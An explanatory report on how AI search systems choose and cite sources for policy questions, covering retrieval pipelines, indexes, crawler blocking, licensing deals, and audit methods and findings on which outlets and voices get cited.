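# Whose voices AI search systems cite and amplify on policy questions

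## How does an AI search system choose the sources it cites?

An AI search system uses a language model to search the web and write an answer with links to sources. Examples include ChatGPT with search, Perplexity, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Google also offers AI Overviews, which are summaries with links above its ordinary search results, and AI Mode, which is for longer and more conversational searches. An ordinary search engine returns a page of links for the reader to choose from, while an AI search system does most of the choosing and shows the reader a few paragraphs with a handful of links.

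Which few sources an AI search system cites matters more for policy questions than for many others, where the choice makes little difference. A policy question is one about what a government, party or public body does or should do, or about the effects of such action. For example, unions, employers' associations, ministries, think tanks and newspapers all publish on the minimum wage and disagree about it, but an answer can cite only some of them. IPPR, a British think tank, writes in its article *AI's got news for you* that AI companies are making "invisible editorial choices".

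Those choices affect what many people read. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 and AI Mode had more than one billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI counted 1.2 billion active ChatGPT users and estimated that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google. OpenAI did not explain how it made the comparison. These totals cover all subjects, not only policy. IPPR found that 24% of people say they use AI to look things up every week.

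Google shows AI Overviews in its search results without users asking for them, whereas people have to choose to open a chatbot. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, they are a core feature of Search that users cannot turn off, though users can click a "Web" filter after searching to see plain links. How often AI Overviews appear depends heavily on the question. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, collected Google's responses in December 2025 and found an AI Overview on 51.5% of 5,000 representative queries from real users. The share was 93.8% when they asked what each sitting member of the US Congress, and each runner-up at the last election, "is known for".

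The same study also asked 1,000 debate questions that are closer to policy than the questions about politicians, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. Of the AI Overviews returned for these, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind Google's chatbot in that test. Only 8.1% of trending searches produced an AI Overview, and the share fell to 4.8% for topics less than five days old. When the researchers wrote the same queries as full questions, 86.2% got an AI Overview, compared with 76.5% as bare keywords. Someone who types a full question about a long-running controversy is therefore much more likely to see an AI Overview than someone checking on this morning's vote.

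### From question to linked answer

Suppose a reader in Ohio asks an AI search system, "Should Congress raise the federal minimum wage?" *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026), building on earlier work, describes a two-stage process that starts with the question and whatever the system holds about the user. In the retrieval stage, the language model turns the question into a set of queries. A search engine typically returns a set number of top-ranked pages for each query, and the system pools them. In the generation stage, the system condenses the pooled pages into extracts or summaries, and the model writes its answer from these, sentence by sentence. Each sentence can cite one or more of the pooled pages, or none.

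A publisher can be excluded before the system looks at any of its pages, because the model chooses the search terms. Google calls this step "query fan-out". In Google's guide for website owners, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT rewrites the question, reviews the first results and may then send narrower queries to other search providers. The Ohio question might become "federal minimum wage 2026", "minimum wage increase job losses study" and "minimum wage bill Senate vote". A charity with a careful report on child poverty would be at a disadvantage, since none of these searches mentions poverty. ChatGPT may also use the user's approximate location or saved memories in a query, so the reader in Ohio could get pages about Ohio's own minimum wage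 that a reader in Texas would not.

Ray (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, reports that ChatGPT now restricts some of its searches to sites it already treats as reliable. She takes this to be a way of cutting spam. Those searches exclude all other publishers before any ranking starts.

Each query then goes to a search index, a stored record of web pages that the search engine consults instead of the live web. Only pages in the index can be returned as results. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in the Search index and eligible to appear there with a snippet (the short preview text under a link), and the site's owner must not have opted the site out of those features. For ChatGPT, the site must allow OpenAI's search crawler, a program that visits pages automatically and collects their contents. An Ohio newspaper that blocks such crawlers may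 have the best local reporting on wages and still not appear in the results.

The system then ranks the results and passes only the top ones to the model. Google uses the same core ranking systems that order its ordinary search results. OpenAI is vaguer, mentioning "multiple factors" and not guaranteeing anyone a place. If the model receives only the top ten pages, a union briefing ranked fourteenth has no effect on the answer.

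The choice of sources is also partly random. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice on each system and compared the two lists of links using Jaccard similarity, the number of pages that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct pages across them (1 means identical lists, 0 means no pages in common). Ordinary Google results scored 0.78, AI Overviews 0.66 and Gemini 0.46. Two people who ask Gemini the same question can see quite different publishers, even if no publisher has changed its site.

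The model next reads an extract or summary of each source. A working paper by labour economists might state its main estimate on page 30, and if the extract covers only the introduction and method, the estimate never enters the answer. The model then writes sentences from the extracts and attaches links. If five newspapers all report the same forecast from the Congressional Budget Office, which does economic analysis for Congress, one link is enough to support the sentence, and the other four newspapers are left out. Google's systems also look for more supporting pages while generating the answer, according to Google's *AI features and your website*, so a link need not come from the first round of searches.

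A source can still drop out at the last stage, when the answer is displayed. The AI Overviews that Grossman and colleagues collected had 9.24 sources on average, but only three were visible without a further click. Google has since added more links inside the text of its answers and lets people mark "Preferred Sources" to see them more prominently. In ChatGPT, a "Sources" button opens a list of the cited pages and other relevant links.

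The search stage seems to affect the mix of sources more than the model's preferences among the results do, at least in Mochizuki and Noguchi's tests on American and Japanese parties.

### Retrieved, cited, used and named

"Source" can mean several things in AI search, and studies that count different things can reach different results. A retrieved source is a page that the search step returns to the model, whether or not the answer links to it. A cited source is a page that the answer links to as support. A used source is a page whose content shaped the answer, with or without a link. An answer can also name an organization in its text, as in "according to the Congressional Budget Office", but link to a different organization's page.

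The Ohio answer could involve all of these. Suppose the model retrieves twenty pages and cites six, including a newspaper article. The sentence beside that link reads, "The Congressional Budget Office expects higher pay for some workers and fewer jobs for others." The answer cites the newspaper but names the budget office. Suppose the next sentence contains a warning that small restaurants would close, which the newspaper attributed to a restaurant owners' association. If the model leaves out the attribution, the answer includes the association's argument without its name. Anyone counting links would record this as a citation for the newspaper.

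Some of the text may come from the language model's training rather than from any retrieved page. Grossman and colleagues found 56 AI Overviews and 121 Gemini responses with no sources. One query in that group asked for the letters of the alphabet and hardly needed a source. With a policy question, it is harder for outsiders to tell which sentences are based on the search and which on training.

Most of the available evidence concerns cited sources, because researchers can see the links and names in an answer. They often cannot see the full list of retrieved pages, and they have to infer which pages the model drew on. Terms also vary between studies, and Grossman and colleagues use "retrieved" for the links shown to the reader, which this report calls cited sources. A link does not prove that the page supports the sentence beside it, and OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated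 or incorrect.

### Which index each product searches

Google confirms that AI Overviews and AI Mode draw on its own Search index. Gemini uses that index too, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Yet AI Overviews and Gemini link to largely different pages from ordinary Google results and from each other. On the debate questions of December 2025, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.24 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.11 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.10 between AI Overviews and Gemini. The fan-out, selection and linking steps between the index and the finished answer are enough to produce these differences, so an audit of Gemini can't stand in for an audit of AI Overviews.

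As of March 2026, Claude searched through Brave, a smaller search engine, according to the same FDD memo. The memo's tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Perplexity runs its own crawler and index, and began selling outside developers access to them in September 2025. Copilot runs on Microsoft's Web IQ, a service that supplies web results to AI products.

ChatGPT's sources are the hardest to identify. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in 2024, it named Microsoft's Bing as one provider but withheld the names of the others (Fortune, 2024). It still lists Bing as a recipient of search queries from the Enterprise and Edu versions, with account details removed. But ChatGPT's sources can no longer be assumed to match Bing's. *ChatGPT built its own search index* (Rudzki, September 2026) examined the data that ChatGPT's servers send to a user's browser while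 producing an answer. Between 21 May and 21 July 2026, that data labelled each result with one of four origins. Three were outside services that copy results from other search engines. The fourth was "Labrador", which Rudzki identifies as a group of OpenAI's own indexes, with separate ones for news, PDF files, Wikipedia, and legal and medical material, among others. He also counts at least eight other providers, including Microsoft's Web IQ and two services that copy Google's results.

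Rudzki works for Peec AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI search, and part of his case rests on job advertisements and guesses about what internal labels mean. There is firmer evidence that OpenAI has an in-house index. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in the US antitrust case against Google that OpenAI began building one in 2023 and hoped to answer 80% of queries from it by the end of that year. He said OpenAI would need at least five years to find out whether it could ever answer all queries that way, even with access to Google's index data. The share of queries answered from OpenAI's own index in late 2026 is not public. A publisher missing from ChatGPT's answers therefore has no single index to check.

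### Crawler blocking and licensing deals

Crawler blocking is a website's instruction to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that automatically read web pages, not to collect or use its pages. Sites usually give this instruction in a public file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that are and aren't allowed. A site's security service, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, can also block crawlers. OpenAI advises site owners to check both, since a site may be blocking OpenAI's crawlers unintentionally.

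One company may run several crawlers for different purposes. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text for training models, while its OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search. A newspaper can use its robots.txt file to block GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot. If it blocks OAI-SearchBot, its pages will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except as navigational links. OpenAI also runs ChatGPT-User, which visits a page when a user's request calls for it. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to these visits because a user initiates them.

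Google's equivalent setting, Google-Extended, lets a site keep its content out of training for Gemini models and out of Gemini's linked answers. It does not cover AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, among them the New York Times, the BBC, CNN, Reuters and *Nature*, that appeared in both ordinary results and AI Overviews for at least 20 queries each but were never cited by Gemini. All 21 block Google-Extended. Sites with the block were also less likely to appear in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, although Google has access to their pages for that purpose. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it.

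At the time of that study, publishers could leave AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search altogether. In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed a rule requiring Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Google began testing a switch with some British site owners that month and was rolling it out by August, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. A site that uses the switch no longer appears in AI Overviews or AI Mode, but Google says the site keeps its standing in ordinary results. The switch does not affect the use of content for AI training, which publishers still control through Google-Extended.

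News publishers block AI systems far more often than most sites do. The public relations firm BuzzStream found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from fetching their pages for answers, a figure that FDD cites. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* found that about 13% of 668,523 sites across the web had a robots.txt rule naming an AI crawler in September 2026, and some of those rules grant access. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is wide. For the reader in Ohio, this means an AI system is less likely to be able to fetch a large newspaper's reporting than a lobby group's website.

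Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its content. The payment can be a share of revenue, as in Fortune's agreement with Perplexity, which covers search results that feature Fortune's articles. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in 2024, it named the Associated Press, Reuters, News Corp, the *Financial Times* and *Le Monde* among its publishing partners. It said the product uses content that partners provide directly as well as results from search providers, so a partner's content can reach the system without a crawler.

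*ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported data that showed no difference in how OpenAI's in-house index served licensed and unlicensed sites, so the evidence so far suggests that paid partners don't get better treatment in what the index returns. The model could still favor them when it chooses what to cite. Deals may also limit publishers' choices. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in July that new deals with Google mean publishers can't opt out of AI indexing, a month after the British regulator had won them that choice.

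## How can one measure whose voice an answer carries?

Researchers who study journalism have counted news sources for half a century. Audits of AI search, which put chosen questions to a system from outside and record its answers, can learn from their methods and mistakes. Leon Sigal's *Reporters and Officials* (1973) counted the sources of stories in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and found that most were government officials. For *Deciding What's News* (1979), Herbert Gans observed journalists at CBS, NBC, *Newsweek* and *Time*. He compared journalists and their sources to dancing partners and thought the sources usually led. Both studies examined who was speaking in a story, whereas most audits of AI search record only which website an answer links to.

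In *Policing the Crisis*, a book about "mugging" as a public issue in Britain in 1972 and 1973, Hall and colleagues (1978) tried to explain why officials dominate the news. They argued that professional rules aimed at neutrality end up favoring institutions, and did not think that owners or ministers simply dictated the coverage. Reporters work to deadlines, so they depend on institutions that produce news on a schedule, such as courts and Parliament. They also have to appear impartial, so they look for people whose position gives them authority: MPs on politics, employers and union leaders on industry, experts on technical matters. Hall and colleagues called such people "primary definers" because they are the first to say what an issue is about. The media then pass that definition on as "secondary definers".

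Something similar could happen in AI search. If a system prefers pages that look authoritative, it will tend to pick the same institutions and the newspapers that quote them.

Philip Schlesinger argued in 1990 that research on journalism was too "media-centric", according to *Bringing the Sociology of Media Back In* (Benson, 2004). He wanted researchers to study what sources do to get into the news, since official bodies compete with one another and outside groups can gain or lose access. *News Sources in the Sociology of the Media* (2024) makes a similar criticism of more recent work and adds that most of it is small in scale. The objection also applies to AI search, because a list of links shows who got into an answer but not who tried and failed, or who wrote the press release behind a cited article.

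Bennett (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, proposed that journalists "index" their coverage to official debate, so that outside voices get into the news mainly when prominent officials already hold similar views. Bennett tested this on the New York Times's coverage of US funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, between January 1983 and October 1986. Two coders read the index summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials and recorded every opinion on the policy, who voiced it and whether it was for or against.

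Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from US government sources and 139 from Americans outside government, including 30 references to opinion polls. When opposition in the House of Representatives collapsed in 1986, opposition from outside government also almost disappeared from the paper, even though polls showed a solid majority against the policy.

In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Tim Groseclose and Jeff Milyo tried to turn source counts into a score for political slant. They placed think tanks and interest groups on a liberal-to-conservative scale according to which members of Congress cited them in speeches, then placed each news outlet on the same scale according to which groups it cited. Of 20 national outlets, 18 scored to the left of the centrist voter.

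Groseclose and Milyo's method works only if politicians and reporters cite groups for the same reasons. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, doubts that they do. A politician usually wants a group that agrees with him, while a reporter may want a tax analyst who knows the subject. If more of the recognized experts work at left-of-center organizations, a reporter who only wants expertise will look liberal. Groups also divide their efforts differently. The conservative Heritage Foundation, for example, put much of its work into persuading legislators. Groseclose and Milyo controlled for some signs of a think tank's quality and got similar results, but Nyhan doubts that those signs capture expertise.

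The result was also fragile. According to VoxEU, John Gasper found that the liberal bias essentially disappears without the citations of one group, the National Taxpayers Union. Groseclose defended his scores with a different measure, which counts phrases typical of each party, such as "death tax repeal". Nyhan compared the two measures on the six outlets scored by both methods. The correlation was 0.36 with all six, 0.94 with only the Wall Street Journal left out, and −0.90 with only the Washington Times left out.

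If an audit finds that AI search answers cite one side's think tanks more often, the system may favor that side. But those think tanks may also publish more on the subject, write pages that are easier to search, or allow AI crawlers that others block.

### Links, domains and voices

Suppose a reader asks whether the government should cap rents, and the answer links to six pages. Three are newspaper articles, two of them from the same newspaper. The others are a housing ministry page, a landlords' association page and a university study. All three articles quote the housing minister. One also quotes the landlords' association, and another quotes a tenants' union.

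| What the audit counts | Total | Newspapers | Government | Landlords' association | Tenants' union | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Domains | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voices | 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The government accounts for one in six sources by link but half of the voices, because three of the newspaper links lead to the minister's words. The tenants' union appears only in the last row. The newspapers are not counted as voices there because they are reporting what others said, though an editorial would count as the newspaper's own voice.

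Bennett's unit, an opinion with a speaker and a direction, is a good model for counting voices. He counted an article about a dispute between President Reagan and the Speaker of the House as two voices, and gave the president's voice the same weight as an undersecretary's or a protest group's. The coders reached a reliability score of 0.94 out of 1. Auditing AI answers takes an extra step, because an answer may use only one sentence of the linked article. An auditor has to open the page linked beside each sentence of the answer and find out who made the claim there. This is slow, and paywalls block some pages, which helps explain why most audits record only the domains cited.

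Domains are easy to extract from links, but they don't always match organizations. SISTRIX (2026), a German company that sells search-tracking tools, lists tripadvisor.com and tripadvisor.co.uk separately, so one company appears as two. Conversely, YouTube's single domain covers both a ministry's channel and a teenager's. Audits also need to clean the links first. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) had to expand the shortened links that Gemini sometimes returns to identify the outlet behind each one.

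Two systems can look more similar when their citations are compared by domain rather than by page. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) compares the citations of ChatGPT versions 5.2 to 5.5 with results from Google and from OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models. Both matched ChatGPT's citations more closely by domain than by exact page.

Auditors also have to decide whether to count a domain once per answer or every time it appears. In SISTRIX's German data from May 2026, Reddit received 11,853 citations per 10,000 ChatGPT answers. That averages more than one per answer, but some answers may not have cited Reddit at all. Counting each domain once per answer would show how many readers could have seen Reddit cited.

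### The API and the product people use

Many audits collect answers through an API because it is cheap and easy to automate, but the results can differ greatly from what users see. *Sources of Truth* (2026) put the same mental-health questions to three products and to related models through their APIs. In English, ChatGPT cited 641 domains, and its ten most-cited domains received 52.0% of citations. The API model, gpt-5.4-mini, cited only 21 domains, and its top ten received 97.4%. It searched the web for only about half of the requests. Google's and Perplexity's API models were much closer to their products. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash cited 457 domains in English and Google's AI Overviews cited 468. The questions were not about policy, but an auditor who used OpenAI's API to study ChatGPT would have greatly overestimated how concentrated its citations were.

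*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports a similar gap on questions that test for social bias. The chat interface cited 72% of all the pages that either version cited in its text, and the API cited 31%. Those shares add up to 103%, so about 3% of the pages appeared in both. The overlap by domain was about 7%.

Collecting the results page itself is safer. Grossman and colleagues did this with SerpAPI, a service that collects Google's results automatically, and checked it against searches from a signed-in laptop. They compared the lists using rank-biased overlap (RBO), which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to agreement near the top. For AI Overviews, SerpAPI's list matched the laptop's as closely as it matched a second SerpAPI list (RBO of 0.67 in both cases).

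### Source types

To compare voices, an auditor has to classify each source as a news outlet, government, party, company, think tank, campaign group, university or platform for users' own posts. In this report, an official source is a government, public agency, legislature or other state body speaking for itself, so a newspaper article that quotes a minister is a news source that contains an official voice. State-controlled media are news outlets whose editorial line a government directs, which excludes publicly funded outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC.

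In practice, researchers combine existing lists that were made for other purposes. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, merged several directories of news sites and matched them against 366,087 citations from conversations in March to May 2025. Only 1,795 of the 83,533 cited domains were news outlets, but they received 9.0% of citations. A small local paper missing from all the directories would not be counted as news.

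Ready-made categories can also mislead. Grossman and colleagues sorted sites with Cloudflare's categories and found that "Education" included encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites. They added a separate marker for .edu addresses. Think tanks are even harder to classify. Groseclose and Milyo's signs of quality included staff titles such as "fellow" and "economist". Nyhan points out that these signs put the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobby group, in the same category as the research organization RAND. Any label based on how an organization presents itself has this problem.

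Labels for political leaning come from audiences or from raters, and researchers dispute how far to trust either. Yang used a score from −1 to +1 based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans share a site's links on Twitter. Minici and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts outlets into seven groups from far left to extreme right. Coverage varies a lot. Yang had leaning scores for 98.6% of the news citations, but Grossman and colleagues found credibility ratings for only about half of the sources on US politicians. The unrated half may well contain different kinds of publisher from the rated half.

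### What to compare the answers with

A finding that 40% of an answer's sources are official means little without a baseline, which is usually another product. Grossman and colleagues compared AI Overviews and Gemini with ordinary Google results. For each query, they pooled the sources from all three systems and checked which systems had returned each one. This method can show whether AI Overviews use government sites less than ordinary Google results do, but not whether either uses them too little, because the data leave out pages that all three systems missed.

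Minici and colleagues used Google News as a baseline. In May 2025 they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, every evening for a week. About half of the topics came from a list of controversial issues, but the researchers asked for news rather than answers about policy. Google News also isn't neutral. Yang notes that earlier audits of search engines and news aggregators found that they favored a small number of popular outlets and leaned liberal. An AI search system that matched Google News exactly would have the same faults.

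One can also compare answers with what people read, or with who takes part in the debate. Bennett suggested a baseline from American political tradition, under which journalists may reasonably give officials a privileged voice unless official debate shuts out a stable majority of the public or officials' conduct looks improper. An auditor could check whether an answer shuts out such a majority by comparing the positions it includes with opinion polls.

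There is no settled baseline for an unbiased answer. Nyhan thinks that all research on media bias lacks an accepted definition of unbiased reporting, and says of political moderation that "the center has no monopoly on truth". Many policy questions are partly factual, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and an answer with equal numbers of links to unions and employers' associations could still get the facts wrong.

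### Measuring concentration

Concentration is how far citations go to a few publishers. The Gini index measures how unequally the cited domains share the citations, from 0 when each gets the same number towards 1 when one gets nearly all. Yang's formula adds up the differences between every pair of domains and scales the total:

G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) ÷ (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of cited domains, xᵢ is the number of citations to domain i, and x̄ is the average number of citations per domain.

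The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers, is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = Σᵢ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the percentage of all citations that go to publisher i. If one publisher has everything, the HHI is 100², or 10,000.

Suppose five domains, each belonging to a different publisher, receive 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations. The total is 20 and the average is 4. The differences between each pair of counts add up to 40, or 80 because the formula counts each pair in both directions. Dividing 80 by 2 × 5² × 4 = 200 gives a Gini of 0.40. The shares are 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, so the HHI is 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,250.

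Adding five more domains with one citation each raises the Gini to 0.46, because the differences now sum to 230 and the divisor is 2 × 10² × 2.5 = 500. The largest share falls from 50% to 40%, and the HHI falls to 2,160. Citations therefore look more concentrated by the Gini but less concentrated by the HHI.

The Gini rises because it compares the cited domains with one another, and adding five small ones makes the large one stand out more. The HHI falls because it depends mostly on the largest shares, which have shrunk. Divided by 10,000, the HHI is the chance that two citations picked at random (with the same one allowed twice) go to the same publisher, and that chance falls from 32.5% to 21.6%. The HHI seems more useful for measuring whose voices readers meet, because a system that cited only two newspapers, ten times each, would have a Gini of 0 but an HHI of 5,000.

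Some audits use a top-20 share, the percentage of citations that go to the 20 most-cited domains. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the most-cited domain has half of the citations or a twentieth. With only ten domains, the equivalent is a top-three share, which falls from 85% to 68% when the five small domains are added.

Ownership also matters. If one company owns the domains with 4 and 3 citations in the first example, the HHI by publisher is 3,850 instead of 3,250, but the Gini for the four owners is still 0.40.

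The size of the audit affects these numbers too. Asking more questions usually turns up more domains that are cited only once, which can raise the Gini even if the system hasn't changed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) finds that citation counts on three AI search platforms follow a power law, with a few domains getting a great many citations and most getting very few. Minici and colleagues found the same Gini, 0.61, for Claude and for Google News, although Google News had surfaced 291 domains and Claude 157. Comparing Gini values from audits of different sizes is therefore risky, and reporting the number of domains alongside them helps.

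### The same question asked twice

An answer is one sample of the many a system could have given. Grossman and colleagues measured Jaccard similarities between two runs of 0.66 for AI Overviews, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.78 for ordinary Google results. This means that about eight, six and nine links out of ten, respectively, stay the same. The 100 queries included shopping and local searches, so the figures for policy questions may be different.

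Small changes in the search could reduce the overlap further. AI Overviews on a phone and on a desktop had a similarity of 0.55, while moving the search from New Jersey to Texas hardly mattered (0.64). After trivial edits to the wording, such as "U.S." for "United States" or a missing question mark, RBO fell from 0.69 to 0.49 for AI Overviews but only from 0.52 to 0.50 for Gemini. When the sources of an AI Overview changed more, so did its text, with a correlation of 0.62 between source similarity and text similarity.

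Auditors can tell real differences between systems from noise by checking how closely each system matches itself. Across all the queries, the similarity between AI Overviews and Gemini was only 0.11, far below either system's similarity to itself, so the two do choose different sources. If the figure had been 0.45, randomness within Gemini could have explained most of the difference between them.

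Repeating a question gives a more precise estimate of how often answers cite a source. If an answer cites a source with probability p, the standard error of the observed share over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a source that appears half of the time, the standard error is 16 percentage points after ten runs and 5 points after 100. So if a think tank appears in five runs out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be as low as a quarter or as high as three-quarters.

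*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* recommends putting a confidence interval around every citation share. It uses the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the collected answers and recalculates the share for each one to see how much it varies. Rankings in its data were unstable well below the top few domains. Checksums, short codes that change when a page's contents change, confirmed that the variation came from the AI systems and not from edits to the cited pages.

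*Ask Again* (2026) studies answers in the form of lists and finds that their stability across repeated runs depends mostly on the individual prompt. An auditor therefore can't measure the variation on one question and apply that figure to the rest. Lists differed even between runs that used the same search query and sources, so an answer can change when its links don't.

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, ChatGPT was more likely to cite pages that it retrieved in more of the repeated runs, so a page that turns up once in ten runs is probably marginal.

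### Sudden changes after updates

Repeating a question on the same day doesn't account for changes to the product over time, and ChatGPT changed several times in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell tools or advice for search marketing, and it covers all kinds of questions, not only those about policy.

In early March, ChatGPT moved to the model GPT-5.3 Instant. Çıtak (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's cited web sources fell about 20% after model transition* that the French consultancy Resoneo analyzed 27,000 answers and found that the average number of domains in each fell from 19 to 15. seoClarity (2026) dates a drop to 8 March and attributes almost all of it to answers with no links, whose share rose from 28% to 48% in the United States. Citations fell again on 19 April, by more than 80% in the United States, Britain and Germany, and 85% of German answers then had no links.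 In May, citations recovered towards their earlier level. An audit of German answers in late April would have found that ChatGPT seldom cites anyone, but that finding would have been out of date a month later.

The mix of sources can change as abruptly as the number. SISTRIX collected 100,000 German-language ChatGPT answers on each of 38 days. On a normal day, 1–2% of citations moved to different domains, but on 22 and 23 May, 47% did. Citations of the newspaper *Die Welt* rose 99% and those of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* rose 124%, while those of Wikipedia fell 14%. On a German policy question, a switch from Wikipedia to national newspapers could change whose arguments readers see.

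SISTRIX links the shift to the arrival of GPT-5.5, but says it can show only a correlation, since OpenAI may have changed the search step at the same time. When asked which model it was, ChatGPT answered "GPT-5 mini" until 22 May and "GPT-5.5" afterwards, which is SISTRIX's evidence for the date. Resoneo's data shows ChatGPT using GPT-5.3 Instant from March, so the two companies may have been testing different versions of the service. Audits should record the account type as well as the model.

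Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from an average of 3.83% in the three weeks to 7 August to 0.52% about a week later, according to data from the tracking company Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). The fall was 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in Google's AI Mode. Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection could be responsible. By October, government health sites, research sites and regulators had risen in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites had fallen, according to data from the search-tools company Ahrefs in Southern's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (2026). Crowe's *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (2026) describes falls of up to 90% in citations of major publishers whose Google rankings had stayed stable.

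In November, Southern (2026) reported in *AI Citations* that most citations that disappear later come back. So an auditor who finds a newspaper or a ministry missing from this week's answers needs to repeat the questions over several weeks before concluding that the system has dropped it.

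## Do a few outlets take most of the citations?

In the spring of 2025, the top 20 news outlets received about two-thirds of the news citations from OpenAI's search models. For Google's and Perplexity's models, the top 20 received less than a third. Yang calculated these shares from AI Search Arena, a platform where people ask two AI search models the same question and can vote for the better answer. The data cover 24,069 conversations over seven weeks, with 12 models from the three companies.

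The questions in this study came from users, whereas most auditors have to guess what people ask. But few of the questions were about politics. Software sorted them into ten topics, including stock prices, diet, song lyrics and battles between fictional characters, and the closest to policy was "news updates". The results show how the models cited news in general, not how they answered policy questions.

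| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News citations | 7,643 | 5,396 | 19,826 |
| News as a share of all citations | 19% | 8% | 8% |
| News outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Most-cited outlet | Reuters (22.8%) | indiatimes.com (4.3%) | BBC (3.2%) |
| Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Reuters, the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and Axios together received nearly half of the news citations from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had already named the first three as publishing partners.

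Google's models look more concentrated than Perplexity's by the top-20 share but less concentrated by the Gini. The two measures differ because Perplexity's models cited 1,430 outlets, many of them only once or twice, which raises the Gini. On average, each of Perplexity's top 20 received about 28 times as many citations as each of its other outlets, compared with about 20 times for Google's models.

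Perplexity's models also produced nearly four times as many news citations as Google's, and a larger sample tends to raise the Gini. Yang doesn't report an HHI, but the shares of the top 20 give a rough estimate of about 800 for OpenAI's models and between 50 and 125 for each of the other two.

Even these figures probably understate the concentration one reader would see. The conversations came from many countries, and the lists of top outlets include Chinese portals, a Russian business site and Indian newspapers. If a system cited only the BBC to British readers and only the *Times of India* to an equal number of Indian readers, the pooled HHI would be 5,000, but the HHI for each reader would be 10,000.

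The mix of outlets cited depended much more on the company than on the model. Yang compared how models spread their news citations across outlets, on a scale from 0 (no outlets in common) to 1 (identical proportions). Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. But the OpenAI models in this test were versions of GPT-4o for developers, not ChatGPT itself. On the mental-health questions described earlier, a developer model cited far fewer sites than ChatGPT did, so the 67.3% may be too high for what ChatGPT's users saw at the time.

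### Fewer outlets than Google News

Minici and colleagues compared GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google News, which gives a sense of how many outlets a reader might otherwise have seen. Over a week in May 2025, they tested 24 topics, including abortion policy, gun control, US tariffs, US immigration policy and marijuana legalization. This audit comes closer to policy than Yang's, although the researchers asked for news articles, not answers.

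GPT-4o-Mini returned almost as many links over the week as Google News (1,657 and 1,677), but they led to only 127 domains, compared with 291 for Google News. On an average topic, the links came from 11.1 outlets for GPT-4o-Mini, 13.1 for Claude, 15.2 for Gemini and 19.8 for Google News. The gap between Gemini and Google News was small enough to be due to chance.

Claude and Gemini also returned fewer links (1,252 and 860), which alone would reduce the number of outlets cited. The researchers adjusted for this, and their conclusions did not change.

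Over the whole week, GPT-4o-Mini had a Gini coefficient of 0.78 and Gemini 0.65, while Claude matched Google News at 0.61. Within individual topics, only GPT-4o-Mini had a significantly higher Gini than Google News.

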